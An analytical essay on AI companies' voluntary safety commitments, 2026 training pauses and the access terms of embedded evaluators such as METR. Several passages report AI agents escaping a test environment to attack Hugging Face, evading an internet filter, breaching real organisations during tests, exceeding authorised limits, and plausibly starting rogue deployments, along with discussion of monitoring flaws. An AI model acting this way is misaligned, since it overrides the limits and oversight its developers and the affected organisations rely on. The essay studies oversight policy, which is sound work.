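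The signatories had not appointed anyone to rule on such disputes. The British government, which had helped obtain the commitments, was also testing Google's models with Google's cooperation, and a public accusation might have put that access at risk. The complaint came instead from campaigners who had not supported the scheme. It did not settle whether Google had broken its commitments, but it prompted the company to respond.

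### Anthropic's lost pause

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is the hardest case for supporters of engagement to explain, because they had often named Anthropic as the company most likely to keep a demanding promise.

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic promised to press the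 US government to act.

| | Second version (2024–2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | To carry out a set of company plans and publish regular reports on risk |
| If a competitor is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | The strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
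| Protection against hackers backed by governments | Expected at higher levels, though never clearly defined | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research dramatically | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic must publish a risk report, with outside review |

Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which could, for example, achieve in one year what took two at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained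 the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it expects such a race, and this is probably when a pause would most reduce the danger from its own models. In that case, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and tell the public about the risk.

In its announcement, Anthropic cited competition, weak political will, ambiguous test results and a report from the research organisation RAND. RAND had judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have quietly solved the problem by making the next safety level easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

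Anthropic deserves some credit for dropping its promise openly, which was bound to produce bad headlines, when it could easily have kept up appearances. Williams and Freund think it had three choices: pause and fall behind, use its exception and argue that the added risk was small, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, but think Anthropic still gave up something useful, because a company that stopped work on its own main product would send a much stronger warning than one that published a worrying report and carried on. They also fear that competitors will drop their own promises without publishing similar reports.

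According to Zvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic probably didn't break them in the literal sense. The earlier text allowed it to revise the policy, and the company says that the situation it fears, in which it would stop while less careful rivals went on, had not yet arisen. But people make promises so that others can rely on them even when they become hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to face that situation.

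The policy's list of changes contains a smaller example. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a government. After the revision, it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question were more likely to come from jailbreaks than from theft. That may be correct, but a company is badly placed to judge such an argument at a time when accepting it makes compliance easier.

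Anthropic did build the ASL-3 protections it had promised, and they remain in place. It says it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". According to its list of versions, it revised the policy twice more in April 2026 and once in May, so an outsider who endorsed the February text would have had three newer versions to review by the summer.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training. Karnofsky had doubted that a voluntary policy would make any frontier company pause. He may still have been right, because most of these pauses followed accidents.

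In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August.

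The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a prior commitment had some effect. OpenAI tightened its safeguards during development, as its framework requires at the Critical level, before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. Without the framework, it might have waited until release. But the attack on Hugging Face less than a month before would have given any company reason to tighten its controls. OpenAI also held Astra back only briefly. It declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, after judging for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

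Anthropic also had accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Version 3.0 did not require these steps. The accidents are enough to explain them, because the breaches had happened during cyber evaluations, which were among the activities Anthropic stopped. The pause was also much narrower than the one Anthropic had once promised, which covered all training of more powerful models.

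OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, and within days said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this episode in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it did not name a test that outsiders could use to check whether it had met that condition.

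A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' summary in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Safety advocates would hope to see a company give up a planned product after a bad test result. But customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, and OpenAI could be liable for the damage.

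After the August pauses, there was political pressure as well. By September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In the middle of the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower development (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*), but President Trump rejected new restrictions that same week.

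| Restraint | Earlier commitment | Accident or test result | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (August) | Probably mattered | Hugging Face attack | Not a clear cause |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks (August) | May have mattered | Hugging Face attack | Not a clear cause |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training (August) | None required it | Three break-ins during tests | Not a clear cause |
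| OpenAI pauses training and other work with tools (September) | May have mattered | An agent evaded an internet filter | May have added to the pressure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unclear | Poor results in internal tests | May have added to the pressure |

Commitments may have helped in a way the table does not show. Companies that had promised to test their models already had teams, tests and procedures when the accidents happened, so they could act within days. Christiano and Karnofsky expected practice to bring this benefit. Measuring it would require comparing these companies with a developer that had similar accidents but no framework, and nobody has published such a comparison.

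The pauses weaken one argument for dropping Anthropic's pledge, which was that a company that stops alone will fall behind. OpenAI stopped twice in two months without any assurance that its competitors would do the same. But its pauses had lasted only weeks by early October, whereas Karnofsky feared that protecting models from governments might take years. A company that is willing to pause for weeks may not be willing to pause for that long.

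### Reporting accidents

The Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance on releasing models, to which OpenAI contributed, asks developers to report safety incidents in a timely way so that others can learn from them and avoid similar ones.

The public often learned about incidents late. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins going back to April. According to Millar, Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

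Some of this time may have passed before anyone at the developer noticed, since Millar writes that Gemini broke into the three companies unknowingly. A fair test would measure the time from discovery to notification, but outsiders rarely know the date of discovery. "Timely" could also mean a day or a month, whereas California's 15-day limit gives regulators a specific deadline to ask about.

Slow reporting particularly weakens the argument for voluntary schemes. If one company had told the others in April or May that models were breaking out of security tests, the others could have checked their own tests before July. Sharing information about risks was one of the 2023 promises, and it would have demanded much less of the companies than a pause.

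### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish a document, appoint an officer or run a type of test, particularly when the promise had a date. They have also carried out costly technical work when they could do it without slowing down, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards. They have been much less reliable about promises that would take resources from their main products or give a competitor an advantage. Companies revised some of these promises before they took effect.

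OpenAI appears to have broken one of its commitments outright. In July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise was unusually precise, but nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company divided its computing power. The shortfall became public only after the team's leaders had resigned and people who knew about the requests had talked to a reporter.

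Exposing a breach therefore requires both precise wording and someone outside the company's control who can see the breach. Anyone could check whether xAI had published its framework by the date it gave, and Hugging Face knew about the attack on its own systems without being told. A promise to stop at a capability threshold is much harder to check, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

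## Do evaluators inside AI companies gain more than the credibility they lend?

An evaluator inside an AI company may see test results, training records and internal discussions that the public cannot. In return, the company can say that independent experts have examined its models, even if those experts saw little or could not publish what they found. METR's record is the best evidence on this exchange, because METR has worked with several companies since before GPT-4's release and has published many of the terms of that work.

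### METR's disclaimer

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. Some people came to see it as an auditor, so in 2024 it clarified that people should not think of it as having audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected its results to affect the decision to release. OpenAI had also not let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or test the final version, which was better in ways that might have made it more dangerous.

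An evaluator can have the same effect as an endorser without endorsing anything. A METR staff member said they did not want to safety-wash by accident, and hoped to correct the belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public about anything really concerning. METR had not praised either company, but its name in OpenAI's account of the testing seems to have been enough for some people to assume that there was oversight.

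METR's clarification is easy to believe because METR gave up some prestige by publishing it. The staff member also thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than any lack of skill or staff at METR. An Anthropic employee disagreed, arguing that nobody was yet able to do strong outside auditing. A critic replied that Anthropic could start by showing METR its models before release, giving it better access, and letting it publish its findings.

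### Two years of changing terms

Companies did give METR more access over the next two years, but they kept a good deal of control over what it published. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, models whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had read the review before publication and asked for one material change, because METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential.

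METR did not change its conclusions, but the missing comparison concerned how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its risk thresholds. It would have helped readers judge whether the advice had made any difference, and influencing a company is one of the main reasons to work with it.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem), and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published that May, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR did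 not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the report itself, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they did approve which of their private information appeared in it, and METR listed several other limits:

- Until it had approved any private information for the report, a company could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part.
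- METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, because it depends on good relations with the companies.
- It sometimes withheld an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.
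- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Silent exit is the most troubling of these. METR prepared a private report for each company before writing the public one, so a company that disliked its results could have withdrawn. Readers could not tell whether a company missing from such a report was never invited, declined to take part, or left after seeing a bad draft. If companies with poor results leave, those that remain look better as a group than all the companies METR examined. There is no evidence that any company left in 2026, but repeating the exercise on these terms would let the worst performers keep their results out of the public report.

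It is less clear that withholding unflattering claims did harm, since a careful researcher drops weak claims whoever they concern. But METR may have required stronger evidence to criticise a company than to say something neutral about it. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers know about the problem only because METR told them. One reader of the report concluded more harshly that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

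Other METR work from the same month suggests that the relationship allowed criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research carried out by AI, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR thought had little value as evidence because of its sample size and the wording of its questions. Three months later, METR staff began a longer assessment inside Anthropic, so the criticism evidently did not end METR's access.

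The terms did not improve steadily. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

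| METR's work | What METR could publish | What it could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude (before March 2023) | Nothing, unless the companies agreed | Nothing, unless the companies agreed |
| Review of tests on gpt-oss (2025) | A report that OpenAI had reviewed | It disclosed one material change |
| Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026) | Its own report, using private information that the companies had approved | It mentioned those it considered highly relevant |
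| Review of OpenAI's monitoring (July to August 2026) | A broad summary | It could not disclose them independently |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (August to October 2026) | Its own conclusions, after redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

### September's promises

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

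Six days after the pledges, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations set out what such an arrangement would need in order to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- **Independence:** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it and never make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
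- **Several viewpoints:** Each company takes in more than one organisation, and they may report where they disagree.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators are reasonably safe from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding continues if they report something unflattering.
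- **Access:** Evaluators see what a senior employee doing similar work would see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Geoffrey Hinton, the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, signed the letter. The chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that later joined OpenAI's programme, and a member of METR's policy staff also signed. Evaluators have an interest in better terms for themselves, but by signing they also gave the public a standard for judging any weaker terms their own organisations later accepted.

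The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

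It is uncertain how much either company gave up, because the sources were anonymous and the companies disputed parts of the account. But if the dates are right, Anthropic changed its position before Reuters published. METR's bargaining, the open letter and Amodei's words are all possible reasons. A company that has publicly promised not to control its evaluators' findings is in a weak position to demand that control in private.

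### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help criminals or competitors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

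OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Each has its own task and terms. Apollo and Transluce published theirs in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

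| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data and documents, depending on the task; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on similar risks | Apollo can talk to approved staff and can ask to talk to others |
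| Publication | No company veto | Transluce controls its own report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; Apollo needs confirmation of what staff tell it |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain how these affect their conclusions |
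| Payment | None to METR | None to METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Duration | Began by mid-October | Six weeks for Transluce, from early December; four months for Apollo |

METR's team at Anthropic has much wider access than Transluce has at OpenAI. METR's team can follow a problem from one internal system to another, much as an employee would. Transluce can examine a handful of models, selected evaluations and many records of earlier tests, but needs OpenAI's agreement to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a useful safeguard because readers will know where Transluce could not look, but it doesn't cover documents that Transluce never learned existed.

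Anthropic withholds model architecture, the design of the model itself, from the evaluators because METR also works for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. To limit leaks, the six also work apart from their own organisation, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means METR's other experts can't check what the six have found.

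OpenAI's rules on conversations are stricter. If an engineer told Apollo's team that the company had cut a safety test short, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it in some other way, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is most likely to find embarrassing. An engineer who knows that the company will review a remark may also decide not to make it.

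The restriction on internal models is also awkward because OpenAI said that its first assessments would concentrate on models during training and internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model, but it can tell the public only what it finds in released ones. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access and redactions. The public therefore has to rely on the committee to act on whatever Transluce finds in unreleased models.

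Time matters as much as access. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Transluce's six weeks are an improvement, but OpenAI can change its training methods and models many times in a year. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

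In its new work at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was less than METR had asked for in its published proposal. The two have also provisionally agreed on another review of OpenAI's monitoring.

### Did they keep the pledge?

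The first phase of OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it has little reason to understate what OpenAI gave it. OpenAI instead presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the accord doesn't define how much an assessor should see. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement left out the pledge of 12 September and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

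Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what Amodei promised, but it falls slightly short of the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on access. Anthropic withholds information about its model's architecture, while the forum allowed exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic also gives most evaluators less than it gives METR. It has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

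OpenAI does better on the forum's condition about several viewpoints, because it chose four organisations with different skills. But Goodfire is an odd fit for a programme of independent assessment, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help. A company may well become safer by hiring good researchers, but they can't also serve as its independent critics.

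Neither company can fully satisfy the condition on retaliation by itself. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a company cannot punish it by cancelling a fee. But METR accepts access and free tokens (credit for using the companies' models), according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and no law obliges a company to keep providing them. Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision and admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank cannot choose its examiner or ask it to leave.

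### The dispute over OpenAI's programme

Several critics thought that OpenAI had broken its word. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She valued interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

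She also pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, which may be the most important omission. A company writes its safety documents knowing that outsiders may read them, so messages between colleagues are more likely to show what staff were worried about at the time and whether anyone listened. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful with these messages, because they also contain a lot of private and commercial information, but Altman had offered the same access an employee has, which would include Slack.

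Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI approve the investigators, choose which staff they meet or set different terms for each organisation. The first condition seems too strict. Transluce reports that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and any company would want to do that before showing outsiders its most valuable secrets. The different terms are harder to defend, because once one organisation accepts a restriction, OpenAI can more easily ask the next to accept it.

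OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a way to get company statements about things they learned informally. The claim about standards is only partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier and already had a more detailed standard for the terms of an evaluation, which Transluce plans to use in its report. But the industry had not agreed to either, and OpenAI could reasonably want to try an arrangement on a small scale first.

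Former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. He thought people should be happy that OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but should also say clearly that it had not done what Altman promised. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. Both points seem right, though OpenAI was under some pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, so it had good reason to bring in respected outsiders.

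### What did the public learn?

OpenAI's new assessors had published nothing from the programme by late November, so the best evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work began in August, before Amodei's pledge, and an Anthropic co-founder described it as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

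METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure.

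Some of this was already public. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

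The report changed informed people's minds. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many readers came to expect powerful AI sooner, though he had expected much the same result. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. Nobody outside Anthropic could have ruled that out without the company's private data, and many people would have discounted the same figure if it had come from Anthropic alone.

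METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own project, went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was less likely to raise such doubts itself, given the pressure Karnofsky had felt to conclude that no threshold had been crossed.

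The public could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers how much was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

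Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He is probably right that the same facts are both a trade secret and a hazard, but outsiders then can't tell whether Anthropic redacted a given passage to protect the public or itself. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could help, and the forum's condition about several viewpoints would provide one.

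### Who gained more?

METR appears to have gained more from its recent work at Anthropic than the credibility it lent. It obtained evidence that nobody else outside the company had, published conclusions that changed informed people's expectations, and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. It also kept its access after criticising Anthropic's reasoning in May. In 2023, by contrast, METR lent its name to two releases but could tell the public almost nothing.

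This is not yet a hard test of Anthropic's tolerance for unwelcome findings. The company was preparing to go public when the November assessment appeared, and investors had little reason to dislike the news that its models were improving twice as fast, though it may alarm people who worry about AI. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The doubt about the early warning threshold was less welcome, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release.

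An evaluator's findings also have to change what somebody does. OpenAI's repairs after the summer review are the clearest example so far, though METR and Redwood had not verified them. There is no sign that Anthropic slowed its research because of the November assessment, and METR had no power to make it.

OpenAI was the first to benefit from its programme. Before Transluce's staff had started work, the company could cite four respected names as evidence that it was honouring the White House Accord. Transluce tried to limit the credibility it lent by publishing its terms in advance, including those it would probably have preferred to change, and by stating that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Its announcement shows how limited the access is, but a legislator who hears only that independent experts are working inside OpenAI could make the same mistake that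 METR had to correct in 2024.

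## When should an outsider join, stay, refuse or leave?

An outsider usually has to answer an invitation before anyone knows whether voluntary schemes delay strict laws, but the outsider can still work out how much delay would make accepting a mistake.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose there will either be a strong law or not, and give each of these a number:

- p, the chance of a strong law if the outsider does not engage
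- V, the good that a strong law would do
- t, the extra good it would do if lawmakers could start from a ready template
- v, the good the voluntary commitment would do without a law if companies kept all their promises
- c, the share of their promises that companies keep
- d, the fall in the chance of a strong law that engagement causes

If the outsider stays away, the expected benefit is pV. If the outsider engages, the chance of a strong law falls to p − d, but the law is worth V + t. The chance of no strong law rises to 1 − p + d, and in that case the commitment is worth cv. The expected benefit of engaging is therefore (p − d)(V + t) + (1 − p + d)cv. Subtracting pV and rearranging gives the rule that the outsider should engage if:

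pt + (1 − p)cv > d(V + t − cv)

The left side is what engagement adds in each of Karnofsky's two futures, weighted by how likely each future is. The right side is the loss from making a strong law less likely. If engagement prevents that law, the public loses V + t but still has the commitment, worth cv.

If the chance of a strong law is 40%, t is 4, c is 0.5, v is 10 and V is 100, then the left side is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6, and the right side is 99d. Engagement stops being worthwhile once it cuts the chance of a strong law by more than about 4.6 percentage points, from 40% to 35.4%. If a strong law were worth only 20 instead of 100, the limit would be about 24 points.

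These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. They do show how two people could agree about everything companies will do and still disagree about engagement, because one of them thinks a strong law is worth five times as much. Changing one input at a time shows which estimates matter most:

| Change to the example | Largest fall in the chance of law worth accepting |
|---|---|
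| None | 4.6 points |
| A strong law is worth 20 instead of 100 | 24 points |
| Companies keep a tenth of their promises instead of half | 2.1 points |
| The chance of a strong law is 80% instead of 40% | 4.2 points |
| The chance of a strong law is 10% instead of 40% | 4.9 points |
| The outsider is responsible for only a tenth of the benefits | 0.5 points |

The chance of a strong law, p, barely changes the limit in this example, because the template and the kept promises are worth about the same. But it caps the harm engagement can do, since a 3% chance can't fall by more than three points. If p is below cv/V, which is 5% here, engagement is worthwhile even if it reduces p to zero.

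Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the pre-emption model described earlier, reached a similar conclusion about environmental groups in Resources' *The Environmental Movement Good Cops and Bad Cops*. He argued that groups that deal directly with companies may divert political will if effective regulation is possible, but can bring about change that would not otherwise happen if special interests have blocked regulation.

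Both sides of the rule count only the outsider's own contribution. So d is how much this person's engagement lowers the chance of a law, not how much the whole scheme does. If they would otherwise have campaigned for a strong law, d should include the effect of losing that campaigning.

The value of d may also be negative, meaning that engagement raises the chance of a strong law, as Hubinger and Christiano expected. A two-point rise would add about 2 to the 4.6 in the example. Someone unsure of d can use an average. If engagement seems equally likely to raise the chance by two points or cut it by six, the average fall is two points, which is within the limit.

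If a weak law copies the industry's own standards, the rule counts that as having no strong law, though such a law might raise c by punishing companies that break their promises. The rule also assumes that the template improves a strong law. If lawmakers copy the template's faults, t could be negative too.

### Exit and voice

An outsider who has joined can apply the rule again, but by then leaving may be harder. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice).

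When critics leave an organisation, it can face less pressure to improve. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better service, and the railways could rely on public money to make up for the lost fares. A joint body funded by AI companies could also survive the loss of its critics, and the companies might then face less criticism in its meetings.

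But voice is stronger when the people in charge know that a member might leave. Suppose a resignation would cost a company the equivalent of $10 million in bad publicity and lost recruits. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance that an adviser will resign over a refused request, avoiding that risk is worth $500,000 to it. If the adviser has publicly made the request a condition of staying, and the company now puts the chance at 80%, granting the request is worth up to $8 million. The adviser gains this influence without leaving, as Sullivan did for two years with his deadline.

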